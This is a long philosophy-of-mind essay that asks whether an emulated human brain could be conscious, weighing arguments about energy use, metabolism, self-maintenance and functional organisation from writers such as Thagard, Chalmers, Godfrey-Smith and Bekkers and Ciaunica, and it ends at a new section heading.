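Some evidence supports this reply. When cells break down ATP, they produce adenosine, which builds up in the brain during waking hours and makes people sleepy. Caffeine works by blocking the receptors that detect it. A by-product of the brain's energy use is therefore also one of its signals, and an emulation that left it out would lack one of the ordinary causes of tiredness. But the engineers could give each patch of simulated tissue an adenosine level that rose with activity and fell during sleep. The program would need to reproduce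 adenosine's effect on the neurons, which it could do without any ATP.

### The power needed for a brain-sized network

Most of Thagard's evidence is about efficiency, so it matters how large the differences are. He cites an estimate from 2020 by Chris Eliasmith and Terry Stewart that an artificial neural network the size of a human brain would need half a gigawatt on the computers of the time, about the output of a nuclear power plant. Compared with a brain's 20 watts, that is

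$$\frac{500{,}000{,}000\ \text{W}}{20\ \text{W}} = 25{,}000{,}000$$

times as much power. At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity would cost $50,000 an hour, or about $440 million a year. A brain's energy at the same price would cost about five cents a day.

This estimate is now six years old, and it isn't a fixed energy requirement for thought. Thagard also mentions TrueNorth, a neuromorphic chip from IBM that has a million artificial neurons and uses 70 milliwatts. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, so matching that number would take 86,000 chips and about 6 kilowatts, or 300 times a brain's power. This calculation doesn't show that 6 kilowatts would run a mind, because it leaves out cooling and communication between chips, and TrueNorth's neurons are much simpler than real ones. Still, the earlier estimate and the 6-kilowatt figure, both based on the same article, differ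 by a factor of more than 80,000, depending on the machine and on what counts as a neuron.

More recently, Jamadar and colleagues (2025) put the brain's power use at about 17 watts and that of a large high-performance computing cluster at about 2 megawatts. They describe the difference as up to six orders of magnitude, but their figures differ by a factor of about 118,000, which is closer to five orders. The cluster is an example of a powerful computer and doesn't emulate a brain, so its power use can't replace the half-gigawatt estimate.

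None of these figures shows that an emulation is impossible. Half a gigawatt is a lot of power for one person, but power stations produce that much. The operators could also run the emulation more slowly. At a thousandth of normal speed, the same network would need roughly half a megawatt, ignoring the power that idle memory uses, so it would no longer need a whole power station. One simulated day would take nearly three years and still use about 12 gigawatt-hours.

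Thagard argues that speed matters to minds as well as to budgets, because an animal that recognises predators too slowly gets eaten. That is a good reason for evolution to have produced fast brains, but the emulated woman could live in a simulated world slowed by the same amount. A simulated dog would run towards her a thousand times more slowly, so she would have as many steps of computation to notice it as at full speed. She would have trouble only when dealing with the outside world, for example in a conversation with her sister.

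Thagard similarly says that a neural network made of toilet paper would be too slow, fragile and energy-hungry to be useful. This is surely true, but it could still be a neural network. If the network went through the right steps over millions of years, the functionalist would have to say that it thought. Many people find that hard to believe, but this is an old problem for functionalism and would remain even if the network needed no energy.

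### Possible in principle, feasible in practice

Other arguments about energy concern what people could build in practice. Some philosophers call computation "medium independent", or substrate independent. Tegmark supports this view with the Church–Turing thesis, which says that a Turing machine can carry out any calculation that a person could do by following definite steps. Thagard objects that the thesis ignores time, space and energy. The objection is correct, but it limits what the thesis shows instead of refuting it. The thesis concerns only which calculations a machine can do in principle, and was never meant to cover how much power they would need.

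Chirimuuta (2026), in *Neuromorphic Computing and Practical Medium Dependence*, develops Thagard's point into a separate concept. On her definition, what a system does is *practically* medium independent if a formal description of the system meets two conditions:

- People could feasibly carry it out in a fundamentally different material, such as silicon instead of living cells.
- It is rich enough to account for everything that scientists have observed the system to do.

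"Feasibly" means within the laws of nature and a reasonable estimate of the resources available to humans, without relying on speculative technology. Microsoft Word, for example, could in principle run on a mechanical computer of the kind Charles Babbage designed in the nineteenth century, but nobody could build one big and fast enough. Nonliving systems can also depend on particular hardware in practice. Chirimuuta expects quantum computers to do calculations that ordinary computers could never finish in a reasonable time.

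She thinks no single description of a brain will meet both conditions. A network that models only the electrical pulses between neurons is feasible to run, but it leaves out the chemical signals that affect learning, among other things. A description of every molecule might account for everything the brain does, but nobody could run it for a whole brain. An emulation needs a description between the two, detailed enough to keep the woman's memory and character and simple enough for a real machine to run.

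Chirimuuta argues that evolution has probably left no such middle level. She gives the example of a person signalling with one arm. If the arm can only be up or down, each signal carries one bit, but if an observer can tell eight angles apart, the same arm can carry $\log_2 8 = 3$ bits per signal. The richer code carries more information by using more of the arm's physical properties, which also makes the code harder to transfer to a different object.

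Digital computers give up this kind of efficiency so that software can run on different machines. They treat one range of voltages as 0 and another as 1, and they spend energy on fans and other equipment to keep other physical effects from interfering. Natural selection strongly favored brains that use little energy, with no pressure to make their processes portable. Neurons therefore use chemical reactions that cells already had, and use electrical pulses, which take more energy, only for signals that must travel far or arrive at a precise time. Chirimuuta concludes that much of the brain's chemistry probably carries information, and that leaving it out would change what the brain can do.

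This is a better argument than Thagard's because it explains why the material might matter. It also applies directly to the emulated woman, whose program leaves out most of her cells' chemistry. But we can't tell how much detail a copy needs just from the fact that evolution favors saving energy. Chirimuuta accepts that brains may be somewhat wasteful, so some of their chemistry may have little to do with thinking. She also cites a 2018 study in which an extremely simplified model of part of the visual cortex did surprisingly well compared with a more detailed one. Even details the brain does use may be easy to copy. The simulated adenosine level would need only a few extra numbers, though if thousands of such chemicals mattered separately at every synapse, the emulation could require an impossible amount of computation.

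Chirimuuta says that further work could estimate how much computing a model of a neural circuit would need if it included the circuit's chemistry. That estimate would help show whether emulation is beyond present power supplies or would need energy on a cosmic scale. Without it, her argument gives a good reason to expect a digital brain to be inefficient, but doesn't establish whether it would be a thousand or a trillion times less efficient than a biological one.

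Even if the penalty were too large, living cells might matter only as a means of performing the function that consciousness requires. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a framework for assessing consciousness in AI, distinguishes two ways consciousness could depend on a substrate. The dependence is direct if the material is part of what makes a system conscious, and indirect if the laws of nature merely allow no other material to perform the required function. Chirimuuta's resource argument and nearly all of Thagard's evidence about energy support indirect dependence. Someone who accepts indirect dependence can still be a functionalist about what a mind is, but doubt that anyone will ever build one from silicon.

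The philosopher David Chalmers holds that if a system is conscious, any system with exactly the same functional organisation, at a fine enough level of detail, will have the same kind of experience. He calls this the principle of organisational invariance. Poczobut quotes him as saying that the principle would stand even if silicon could never reproduce a brain's organisation, because it only concerns what would follow if something did.

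The answer protects the principle, but it doesn't help anyone who hopes to be uploaded. Poczobut calls Chalmers's claim almost tautological, and says it would gain empirical content if someone could identify even one pair of functionally identical conscious systems made of different materials. Nobody has done so. He therefore thinks it reasonable to consider the alternative hypothesis that only biological material can have the right organisation. "Almost tautological" seems too strong, since many philosophers deny that a perfect functional copy would have to be conscious. But he is right that the principle gives no evidence that such a copy can exist.

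### Replacing a brain one neuron at a time

Chalmers's best-known argument for the principle imagines a gradual change from neurons to silicon. Applied to the woman before her emulation, it runs as follows:

1. Surgeons replace one of her neurons with a device that responds to every signal as the neuron would have done and has the same effects on its neighbours.
2. The neighbouring neurons receive the same signals as before, so the rest of her brain carries on unchanged, and so does her behaviour.
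3. The surgeons repeat the operation until no neurons are left.
4. The finished system has the same functional organisation as her brain. It behaves as she would have done, and says that it is conscious.
5. If the finished system has no experiences, they must have disappeared along the way, either suddenly or gradually.

If her experiences disappeared suddenly, a single neuron would have made the difference between a full mental life and none. If they faded, at some stage she would complain of a bad toothache as loudly as ever and reason normally about calling a dentist, but feel almost nothing. She would be badly wrong about her own pain, although her reasoning was sound. Chalmers finds both outcomes implausible and concludes that her experiences would remain.

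Thagard objects to the idea that surgeons could replace the neurons without changing how the brain works, though he doesn't dispute what Chalmers says about fading. Neurons operate in connected groups, and both the connections and the signals between them need energy. Silicon chips are larger than the groups of neurons they would replace, so they would be hard to fit inside the skull. Chips and neurons also work at different speeds, which makes them hard to coordinate, and the surgeons would have to supply electricity to tissue that runs on glucose. Thagard draws a comparison with artificial hearts, since a heart has a much simpler job than a brain. Surgeons implanted the Jarvik heart in a patient in 1982, but decades later artificial hearts were still only temporary replacements, partly because of problems with durability and power supply.

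The objection about size is the easiest to answer, because Chalmers allows the replacement parts to be processes in an outside computer that communicates with the brain. Timing is also less of a problem than it seems, because a neuron's pulse lasts about a millisecond and a signal in an optical fibre travels ten kilometres in about a twentieth of a millisecond. A chip that would otherwise respond too quickly could delay its response.

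Energy makes it harder to replace a neuron with an artificial one. In *Questioning computationalism*, Abram Demski, who is broadly sympathetic to the computational view, asks how an artificial neuron would get its power and whether it would match a real neuron's metabolism as well as its firing and rewiring. An artificial neuron that didn't use glucose and oxygen would leave more for its neighbours. It also wouldn't release waste products such as adenosine, and nearby blood vessels, which respond to neurons' activity, might behave differently. If any of this affects thinking, the device would have to reproduce it. Demski thinks that a device that could fit into the brain in exactly the same way starts to become hard to believe in, or at least would require huge technological advances.

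A defender can accept this and add each relevant chemical effect to the list of things the device must do. This makes the surgery more difficult but doesn't change the form of the argument, which is about what would happen to her experiences if the replacement worked. Thagard is right, however, that merely imagining the replacement gives no reason to think that silicon could do the job. Steps 1 and 2 *assume* a device that reproduces everything relevant about a neuron. So although the argument may support functionalism, it can't show that a practical emulation would meet the functionalist's standard.

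Most of these obstacles also concern the mixed brain, which the emulated woman never had. Engineers scanned her brain and ran the whole program on a computer, so no chip had to fit inside a skull, keep pace with living tissue or share its blood supply. Her program must still capture the right details, and somebody must pay for the electricity, but Thagard's comparison with heart surgery doesn't apply to her.

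Demski raises a different problem, which depends on whether the patient knows about her artificial neurons. If she doesn't, she can't look after them properly, and a hospital might put her in an MRI scanner that damages them. If she does, she will behave differently from the original, so the copy is no longer perfect. But a perfect functional copy only has to respond as the original would to the same information. If doctors falsely told the original woman that she had artificial neurons, she would avoid MRI scanners too. Demski's case still shows that a copy of her mind wouldn't automatically know how to look after its new hardware.

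### Neurons that compete for energy

In *Competition in the brain*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (2008) suggests that energy supply could be an important difference between computers and brains. In a computer, every circuit gets all the electricity it needs, however useful it has been. Neurons, he thinks, have to compete for energy and raw materials, and the successful ones are those that connect well and influence the rest of the network. Dennett had spent decades defending the comparison between brains and computers, and had once described the mind as something like a committee of simple machines, but he came to think that this made the brain sound too orderly.

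Dennett thinks this may explain why people feel that a computer could never care about anything. Nothing inside it is at risk, so it has no need to care. But he doesn't think silicon is the reason, and asks why it should be less suited to caring than organic molecules.

Dennett developed the idea in a 2013 talk, transcribed as *If brains are computers what kind of computers are they*. His main example is an experiment by the neuroscientist Michael Merzenich, who mapped the areas of a monkey's brain that respond to touch on each finger. Researchers then sewed two of the monkey's fingers together for a few weeks and mapped the areas again. A single, smaller area now responded to the joined fingers, and the brain was using the freed tissue for other purposes. Dennett explains this by saying that neurons without work look for some, because otherwise they will die.

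The experiment shows that brain tissue can take on a new function, but not that a need for energy causes the change. In a passage quoted in *Dennett on the selfish neuron etc*, Dennett proposes that an idle neuron stops receiving certain chemicals that regulate its activity, then loses the receptors for them, and finally dies. Demski doubts that idle neurons die, since neurons get a basic supply of energy whether or not they are active. Many neurons do die early in development when they fail to make the right connections, but that doesn't show that neurons in an adult brain must be active to get energy.

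In his talk, Dennett says that the anthropologist Terrence Deacon goes further. AI researchers usually leave problems such as capturing energy and self-repair for later. A chess program, for example, gets its power from the wall, and its designers concentrate on chess. Deacon thinks this produces a "parasitical" design, which relies on others to keep it going, and that adding a metabolism later can't fix it. If he is right, software that never had to keep itself running will have the wrong structure for real intelligence. Dennett doesn't agree with Deacon's book but thinks its arguments are worth taking seriously.

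One commenter on the talk said programmers could simply put the competition into the software. Demski had the same reaction, and notes that genetic algorithms have worked this way for decades. Hintze's self-copying language models also competed under a limited budget of computation. An emulation's engineers could give each simulated neuron an energy store that ran down as it fired and filled up when its neighbours used its signals. A neuron that ran short would lose connections. If such competition helps a brain to reorganise itself, it could do the same for the emulation, even with a steady supply of current to every transistor.

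This reply works against Dennett's version, because he says competition matters and the material doesn't. It also makes the emulation harder to build. A program that copied the woman's wiring but gave every neuron unlimited energy might reproduce her thoughts on the first day and then learn differently from her. But because it would emulate an adult, it would start with connections that competition in her living brain had already shaped. Deacon's complaint about designers who leave energy until last is therefore less serious for an emulation than for a chess program.

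Deacon could still object that the simulated neurons would be competing for something that doesn't keep the emulation running. Demski illustrates this problem with a thought experiment he credits to a colleague named Sahil. Aliens secretly scan a man who is adjusting his blankets to stay comfortable, then run a perfect simulation of him and his room. The simulated man keeps adjusting his simulated blankets. The computer running him could overheat and stop, but nothing he does about his own temperature will cool it, so his concern for his survival is no longer connected to what keeps him running.

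Demski answers that someone could just tell him. Sahil agrees that a simulated person could learn to look after the hardware, but expects this to be harder than Demski does. People whose lives depend on machines already do something similar. A patient on a ventilator can't feel the battery running low, but she can read the gauge and call a nurse. The emulated woman could check the data centre's temperature and backup generators if the operators gave her access to the readings.

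## Does a mind have to be alive to be conscious?

If a gauge showed that the emulated woman's backup generator was running low, she might say that the reading frightened her. Some philosophers and scientists doubt that she would feel any fear, because she would not be alive. They make different claims, each of which needs its own argument. One is that everything known to be conscious has been alive. Another is that living matter does something on a very small scale that consciousness needs. The most ambitious is that only a thing that keeps itself in existence can be a subject, meaning something that has experiences.

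### Every known mind has been alive

The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, in *Mind, Matter, and Metabolism*, observes that every system that clearly has a mind is alive. Nearly all the disputed candidates, such as simple animals, are alive too, and sophisticated AI systems are the exception. He also notes that, as far as anyone knows, every organism with a metabolism does something a little like thinking. The bacterium *E. coli*, for example, compares the chemicals around it with those it sensed a few seconds earlier. It swims straight on if conditions are improving and tumbles at random if they are getting worse. A digital camera also senses and computes, but it doesn't use the results to keep itself going.

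Every known mind has been alive, but this is weak evidence about emulations, because every known mind has also consisted of cells, contained water and descended from the same ancestor. A functionalist can explain the pattern just as well by saying that only evolution has so far produced the organisation that consciousness needs, and that evolution works on living things. To tell whether consciousness needs life or only that organisation, we would need something with a brain's organisation but no life, which is what an emulation would be.

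Being alive isn't enough for consciousness either, on most views. An exception is biopsychism, which holds that every living thing has some experience. Godfrey-Smith doesn't dismiss it, but he works with a more modest view, in which metabolism creates a minimal kind of self and experience begins only when an organism senses and acts in richer ways. He thinks there is good reason to speak of degrees of experience from the Cambrian period onwards. Animals with legs, claws and sophisticated eyes appeared in that period, which began about 540 million years ago.

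Biological resemblance to humans might still matter. The Digital Consciousness Model, which the research organisation Rethink Priorities released in January 2026, uses evidence about a system to revise the probability that it is conscious. The model combines several perspectives on consciousness, one of which is based on a system's biological likeness to humans. Rethink Priorities applied it to language models from 2024, the simple 1960s chatbot ELIZA, chickens and humans. The evidence counted against the language models being conscious, but not decisively, and much less strongly than it counted against ELIZA. An emulation would presumably do well on perspectives concerned with thinking and badly on the biological one. Its overall result would depend on the disputed question of how much weight the biological perspective deserves.

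### The molecular storm

Godfrey-Smith's main argument is about the physical conditions of metabolism, which takes place in water at a scale of nanometres. Water molecules strike each large molecule in a cell trillions of times a second, and the large molecules shake and change shape without any outside power. The parts of a cell that make proteins can't exert forces as strong as those hitting them, so they work by nudging the random motion in useful directions. The biophysicist Peter Hoffman calls this motion a "molecular storm", and argues that such devices can run entirely by themselves only at this scale.

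The storm helps with an old puzzle. In 1714 Gottfried Leibniz imagined enlarging a thinking machine until a visitor could walk around inside it, as in a mill. The visitor would find parts pushing one another and nothing that explained a perception. Godfrey-Smith replies that a visitor to an enlarged cell would see something quite different, and that intuitions about mills are a poor guide to what a cell could do. This is a fair answer to people who think no physical thing could have a mind, but it doesn't show that a mind needs the storm.

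He argues that in a brain, processing information and staying alive are partly the same activity. Nitric oxide, a small molecule, spreads between neurons, blood vessels and supporting cells, and affects how synapses change. A neuron that receives the same stimulus several times responds a little differently each time, and learning can build on this sensitivity to its own history. Engineers, by contrast, design computers so that running them changes them as little as possible.

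Godfrey-Smith presents this as a kind of functionalism. In broad terms, a computer and a person can both perceive, learn and decide, but in detail they do different things, and he thinks the detail matters more than functionalists have usually supposed. He doesn't say that a computer's thinking is fake or that silicon is the wrong material. He sees no reason to believe that an ordinary computer could have experiences much like ours, but he doesn't argue that it could have none.

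His view gives him an answer to Chalmers, who has a second argument alongside the one about replacing neurons one by one. It is known as "dancing qualia" (qualia are the felt qualities of experience, such as the redness of red). Suppose engineers build a computer that does everything the woman's brain does, and link it to her body by radio. Someone then flips a switch back and forth, so that her brain and the computer take turns controlling her. If experience depended on the material, hers would change with each flip, yet she would carry on talking and notice nothing. Chalmers finds this so implausible that he concludes experience doesn't depend on the material.

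Godfrey-Smith denies that anyone could make the switch without changing what the woman does. The timing of her movements would differ, and so would the way she varied an action when repeating it. These differences might be tiny, and nobody thinks a slightly slower reaction removes a person's experience, but he treats them only as signs of much larger differences inside her. This is a good reply to Chalmers, whose argument depends on everything relevant staying the same. The reply leaves open whether the inner differences affect what she feels or only how her brain produces the feeling.

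An emulation in an ordinary data centre would lack most of the fine-grained activity, so on this view nobody should assume that the woman's experiences resemble a human's. A self-repairing artificial body would not be enough if her program ran on ordinary chips while separate machinery did the repairs. Thinking and upkeep would have to affect each other continually, as they do in a brain. Godfrey-Smith allows that engineers might achieve this, though by a different route from familiar AI and robotics.

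Other writers single out features of living brains. Dror, Bergerbest and Salti summarise three such views in *Artificial Intelligence as an Opportunity for the Science of Consciousness*. The neuroscientist Anil Seth defends biological naturalism, and doubts that the functions relevant to consciousness can be separated from the biological processes that carry them out. He also warns that people over-attribute consciousness to machines that use language well, because they treat language as a mark of consciousness and project human qualities onto things that aren't human. This is a good reason not to infer consciousness from a chatbot's fluency, but the case that an emulation would be conscious rests on the internal causes it copies from a brain, not on how well it talks.

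Milinkovic and Aru point to three features of computation in brains: continuous changes and sudden events influence each other, processes at every level from molecules to the whole brain depend on one another, and the brain's activity keeps reshaping its structure. Dror and colleagues object that this doesn't yet show why consciousness should need these features, which might only be part of the way evolution happened to produce consciousness.

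Buonomano argues that a digital computer can't support the felt flow of time because it works in steps and can be paused without affecting the result, whereas a brain changes continuously. But the voltages in a running chip also change continuously, and being able to pause a process doesn't show that nothing is happening while it runs. He would still need to explain why the program's steps, rather than the physical activity behind them, should determine whether there is any experience.

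### Having something to lose

In *The Phenomenon of Life* (1966), the philosopher Hans Jonas observed that an organism keeps its form while its matter changes. It doesn't need any particular piece of matter, but it must keep taking in new matter or die. Jonas thought that this need gives an organism a concern for its own existence, and that inner life begins with that concern. Evan Thompson built on Jonas in *Mind in Life* (2007), arguing that life and mind have the same basic organisation.

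Hans Moravec had started from the same fact, that the body's matter is continually replaced, and concluded that only the pattern counts. For Jonas and Thompson, what counts is that the organism replaces its own matter and will stop existing if it fails to. An emulation in a data centre has the pattern, but it relies on technicians to replace its hardware.

The most technical recent version comes from Bishop and Nasuto (2026), in *From Maps to Metabolism*. They say that hunger makes an animal look for food and also matters to the animal's body. They think consciousness needs "strong" embodiment, in which the materials, the structure and the control processes all produce and sustain one another. An ordinary robot has only "weak" embodiment, because engineers made its parts and joined them to a controller.

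They take their account of it from Rosen, who required organisms to make all their own catalysts. In simplified form, his scheme is

$$A \xrightarrow{\;f\;} B \xrightarrow{\;\Phi\;} H(A,B).$$

Here $f$ is the metabolism, which turns raw materials $A$ into products $B$. The repair process $\Phi$ uses those products to make a new $f$, chosen from $H(A,B)$, the set of possible ways of turning $A$ into $B$. In an organism, the products $B$ must also make $\Phi$. Rosen called this loop "closure to efficient causation", where an "efficient cause" is whatever makes a thing.

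According to Bishop and Nasuto, Rosen's student Aloisius Louie proved that a system has this closure completely or not at all. They conclude that adding more mechanical or computational parts will never produce it. They compare this to approximating a curve with straight segments, which can get as close as anyone likes while every segment stays straight.

The conclusion doesn't follow from the all-or-nothing property alone. An electrical circuit is also either closed or open, and adding one wire can close it. Closure also separates organisms from machines less neatly than it seems to. People can't make vitamin B1, which the body needs to make a substance that helps enzymes break down glucose. People aren't fully closed if the vitamin counts as part of a catalyst. If it instead counts as raw material because the body modifies it, similar leniency could apply to what a self-building machine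 gets from outside.

Even a flawless proof would only show what organisms are. To draw a conclusion about consciousness, Bishop and Nasuto also need the premise that nothing can have experiences unless its own existence is at stake for it. They support this with the work of Mark Bickhard, who argues that a representation is correct if acting on it helps a system maintain itself, and incorrect otherwise. Correctness would then depend on the system's own needs rather than on an outside interpreter. This account works well for a bacterium's sense of where sugar is, but less well for an astronomer's belief about a distant galaxy, which can be true without helping to keep anyone alive.

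The laboratory evidence that Bishop and Nasuto cite doesn't settle whether a mind has to be alive to be conscious. In one experiment, Warwick and colleagues (2010) used a culture of living rat neurons to control a small robot. The neurons received signals from the robot's sensors and sent back commands. Bishop and Nasuto report no sign of understanding or independent agency, which they attribute to the lack of a whole, self-maintaining body. But a functionalist would have predicted the same result, because a dish of neurons also lacks the organisation of a brain.

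Their other example is *Stentor coeruleus*, a single-celled organism that contracts when touched, but less often if the touches continue. The chemistry behind this learning resembles that of learning at animal synapses, and a dividing cell can pass the memory on to its daughters. Bishop and Nasuto emphasise that the learning is simply this chemistry, with no program behind it. But the example also shows that a cell without synapses can learn in a way people once associated with nervous systems, as functionalists would expect.

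The emulated woman is a hard case for this approach. Her desires would be copies of desires that developed in a living body. She might dread losing her memories or never seeing her sister again, and by her own standards these would be real losses. A defender of the stake requirement would say that she only calculates about loss, because nothing in the hardware depends on what she does. That would be true of the hardware, but the argument assumes that a threat to her memories can matter to her only if her own activity maintains the machine.

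If her artificial body made and repaired all its parts, including the processors she ran on, Bishop and Nasuto would have to take more seriously the possibility that she was conscious. They say their argument leaves artificial consciousness possible, and that the relevant physical processes could differ between systems.

### The reply about data centres

Bekkers and Ciaunica (2026) reach a firmer verdict in *Position*, a paper they presented at the machine-learning conference ICML. Their theory, Biological Idealism, requires every subject to be autopoietic, or self-producing. It starts from idealism, the view that reality is at bottom experiential and that matter is how it appears from outside. The paper compares reality to an ocean in which a stone is a ripple and a subject is a whirlpool that holds itself apart from the surrounding water. On this view, a living body is what such a subject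 looks like to others.

Bekkers and Ciaunica begin with an argument from the philosopher Jaegwon Kim. If every physical event has a sufficient physical cause, a pain can't make someone wince unless the pain is itself a physical event. Functionalists conclude that pain is whatever plays a certain causal role. Bekkers and Ciaunica agree that the mental and the physical are identical, but deny that a causal role makes them identical. They say the firing neurons are the outward appearance of the pain, so copying the neurons' role into another material wouldn't necessarily reproduce the pain. They call mind uploading incoherent.

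Idealism doesn't by itself rule out conscious computers, because if all matter is an appearance of something experiential, a server might be the appearance of a subject too. Bekkers and Ciaunica rule them out with an argument from physics. Anything distinct from its surroundings tends to dissolve into them, and Bekkers and Ciaunica say that only self-production can actively maintain a boundary. A data centre has no such boundary, so nobody can say whether the AI's mind would end at the chip, the walls of the building or the power station.

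The whirlpool they use as an image keeps its shape for as long as water flows through it, but it doesn't make water or build a wall around itself. The dusty plasma that Hinrichs and colleagues described doesn't make its own dust either. A pattern can therefore hold together without producing itself, so thermodynamics alone can't support the claim that subjects need self-production.

Bekkers and Ciaunica consider the objection that an AI has a metabolism of sorts because its data centre consumes energy to keep running. They answer that this confuses the support system with the program. The data centre uses the energy, while the AI is a logical pattern on hardware that doesn't need the pattern to stay intact. If someone cuts the power, the hardware stops carrying out instructions but doesn't die. When an organism's metabolism stops, its body starts to decay, because metabolism had kept it in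 order.

This refutes the view that using a lot of energy amounts to having a metabolism. A kettle also uses energy, but it has no metabolism. Boden's distinction between needing energy and using it to build a body leads to the same conclusion. The reply's two other suggestions are less convincing.

The fact that hardware has no interest in surviving doesn't show that an emulation running on it has none. The carbon atoms in a neuron have no interest in anyone's survival either. If a person has an interest in living, that interest belongs to the whole organised system.

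The other is that a power cut does the machine no harm. That is true of the chips, but the supposed subject is the process running on them, which ends at once, and the contents of the machine's working memory are lost within moments. Bekkers and Ciaunica rightly separate the program from its support system, but then judge the program by what happens to the support system. The remaining part of the reply is correct: the woman's thinking doesn't build or repair anything that keeps her running, though this has nothing to do with where the electricity comes from.

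The reply also applies only to ordinary data centres. Bekkers and Ciaunica say that their standard doesn't depend on carbon, and that a silicon system that truly produced itself would be a new form of life and a candidate subject. They also say that a machine fails their standard if it uses ready-made parts or a control system designed by someone else. An artificial body for the emulated woman would fail at first, because engineers would have built it. Once it had replaced every part with one it had made from raw materials, only its design would come from outside. A baby's genes also come from outside, so it isn't clear why an inherited design should count against the machine.

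Bekkers and Ciaunica also require that a subject have grown through a history of struggling to maintain itself. The artificial body would lack this history at first, although the brain that engineers scanned had one. But they also say that an atom-for-atom copy of a person must have experience. A newly assembled copy would have no history of growth, so their two principles contradict each other on whether it would be conscious.

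Finally, Bekkers and Ciaunica use "conscious" in an unusual way. By consciousness they mean the underlying condition of living through things as a self-maintaining body, not the felt quality of experience, so a person under deep anaesthesia is still conscious in their sense. Someone who wonders whether the emulated woman would feel pain is asking about felt quality. They reply that feeling without a living body would be so unlike ours that it would need another name, but renaming the feeling wouldn't make it less painful.

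### Is the right organisation enough?

Functionalists hold that an emulation with the right causal organisation would be conscious whether or not it was alive. Bishop has argued that this view makes consciousness far too common. He argues that someone could devise a code matching the successive states of a rock to the steps of any computation, so rocks would be conscious if computation were enough.

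Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, answer by requiring that the organisation belong to the system itself and not to an observer's code. They illustrate this with a tiny system that has two stored values, $x$ and $y$, each either 0 or 1. At every step it also receives an input $u$, and the stored pair changes according to the rule

$$(x, y) \mapsto (y,\ x \oplus u).$$

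The new $x$ is the old $y$, and the new $y$ is 1 if the old $x$ differed from the input and 0 if they matched. The system outputs $x$. One machine could do this by updating two memory cells. Another could use an enormous table that lists the right output for every possible series of inputs. Nobody could tell the two apart from outside. But if an engineer reached into the first machine and set $y$ to 1, its later behaviour would change in line with the rule, whereas nothing in the table corresponds to $y$. The machines therefore have different internal organisation, and the difference doesn't depend on how anyone describes them.

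Kanai and Ma then prove that if consciousness depends only on organisation of this kind, any two systems that share it are alike in consciousness, even if people call one of them a simulation. They admit that the theorem follows almost immediately from the definitions. They also give a version for imperfect copies, in which a copy whose organisation differs from the original's by less than $\varepsilon$ has experiences that differ by less than $L\varepsilon$, where $L$ measures how sharply experience changes with organisation. Nobody knows the value of $L$ or how to measure the differences. Godfrey-Smith's position could be restated as the claim that leaving out metabolism makes $\varepsilon$ large.

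Kanai and Ma's argument shows that "it's only a simulation" is an incomplete objection, because a critic also has to name the organisation that is missing. The theorem doesn't show that the emulated woman would be conscious. Kanai and Ma leave open whether an ordinary digital computer could have the required organisation, and they say that if metabolism or heat flow matters to consciousness, a copy must include it.

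In response to an earlier paper by Kanai, Bishop and Nasuto say that "the right organisation" is still an abstract category, and that somebody has to decide which systems belong to it. But "metabolism" and "closure" are also categories with many different members, and nobody concludes that a cell's metabolism depends on an observer. Their better point is that two systems might go through the same pattern of causes while only one has anything at stake. But a cell's self-maintenance is itself a pattern of causes, so Kanai and Ma could add it to the list of what a copy must reproduce. The two sides would then disagree about whether a copy has to build a physical body or only needs states that affect one another as the body's do.

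Dror and colleagues try to avoid that dispute by describing the self in terms of information. They draw on David Krakauer and colleagues' theory that an individual is something that carries information from its past into its future and keeps some independence from its surroundings. Membranes and chemistry aren't part of the theory. Dror and colleagues combine it with their own account of experience, in which a system fits each new input into a history that is already under way. They stress that this history has to belong to something that distinguishes itself from its environment, since being shaped by the past is too common to be enough.

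The emulated woman might well qualify in an ordinary data centre, because what she thinks tomorrow would depend heavily on what she remembers today and hardly at all on the temperature of the building. But if life matters because a living thing can fail to survive, a measure of information leaves out that possibility. A bank might also qualify, since its records carry its past into its future. Dror and colleagues present their framework as something to test on artificial systems. It is more useful for picking out candidates than as a reason to think they feel anything.

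### Where the views leave the energy source

The table compares the verdicts. It supposes that the artificial body makes and replaces all its own parts, including the processors.

| View | Emulation in an ordinary data centre | Emulation in a self-maintaining artificial body |
|---|---|---|
| Godfrey-Smith | No reason to expect experience like ours | Possible, if thinking and upkeep are closely interwoven |
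| Jonas and Thompson | Not a subject, since it doesn't maintain itself | A better candidate, if the upkeep is its own |
| Seth | Probably not conscious | More plausible, if the whole is sufficiently life-like |
| Bishop and Nasuto | Not conscious | Open, if body and controller produce each other |
| Bekkers and Ciaunica | Not conscious | A candidate as a new form of life, but not as an upload |
| Kanai and Ma | Conscious if it has the relevant organisation and consciousness depends on that | The same |
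| Dror and colleagues | Possible, if it is an individual in terms of information | The same |

The energy source doesn't matter on any of these views. The bacterium that Ishii's group grew on an electrode lives on electric current, yet it has a molecular storm inside it, makes its own enzymes and membrane, and dies if it fails to make them. It would pass every test of life that these writers propose. A data centre powered by sugar fuel cells would use the same fuel as a brain and still fail those tests.

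Bishop and Nasuto come closest to treating energy itself as important. They note that ATP powers a neuron's ion pumps and also acts as a signal between cells. But this point concerns the form energy takes inside the body, not its original source.

### What could count as evidence

Bekkers and Ciaunica predict that if surgeons gradually replaced a person's neurons with silicon devices that did the same job, the person would feel increasingly detached and unreal, until no experience was left. They say that a patient who behaved normally and reported no change after complete replacement would be evidence against their theory.

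But they also expect the silicon brain to simulate conscious behaviour flawlessly, which would include saying that everything felt normal. The patient's report would then be the same whether their theory was true or false, so it couldn't count against the theory. If the patient instead complained of feeling unreal, the devices would have changed her behaviour and so would not be doing the same job as her neurons. Elsewhere in the paper they say that no experiment could decide between idealism and its rivals, which fits their metaphysics better than the prediction does.

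They find some indirect support in artificial limbs. Between 90 and 98% of people who lose a limb still feel it vividly, and one user described putting on a prosthesis as "fitting a dead thing to your live body". Amputees can come to feel that a rubber hand is their own, but only when they see and feel touches at the same moment. Surgery that connects the remaining nerves to muscle and skin makes a prosthesis feel more natural. A functionalist can explain all of this, because an ordinary prosthesis sends the brain very few of the signals that an arm would, and the surgery restores some of them.

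Imperfect replacements would be more informative than perfect ones. Suppose a device replaced a small part of a patient's visual cortex, copying its electrical pulses but none of its chemistry, and she said colours had become faint. Engineers could then add the missing chemical effects one at a time. If her colours returned once a lifeless device reproduced the effects of nitric oxide and adenosine, that would favour fine-grained functionalism. If only living tissue restored them, even after the device matched every measurable signal, biological naturalists would have their best evidence so far. The patient would need enough of her own brain left to notice and describe the change, so such an experiment could test part of a mind but not a complete emulation.

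## When would an emulated mind be dead?

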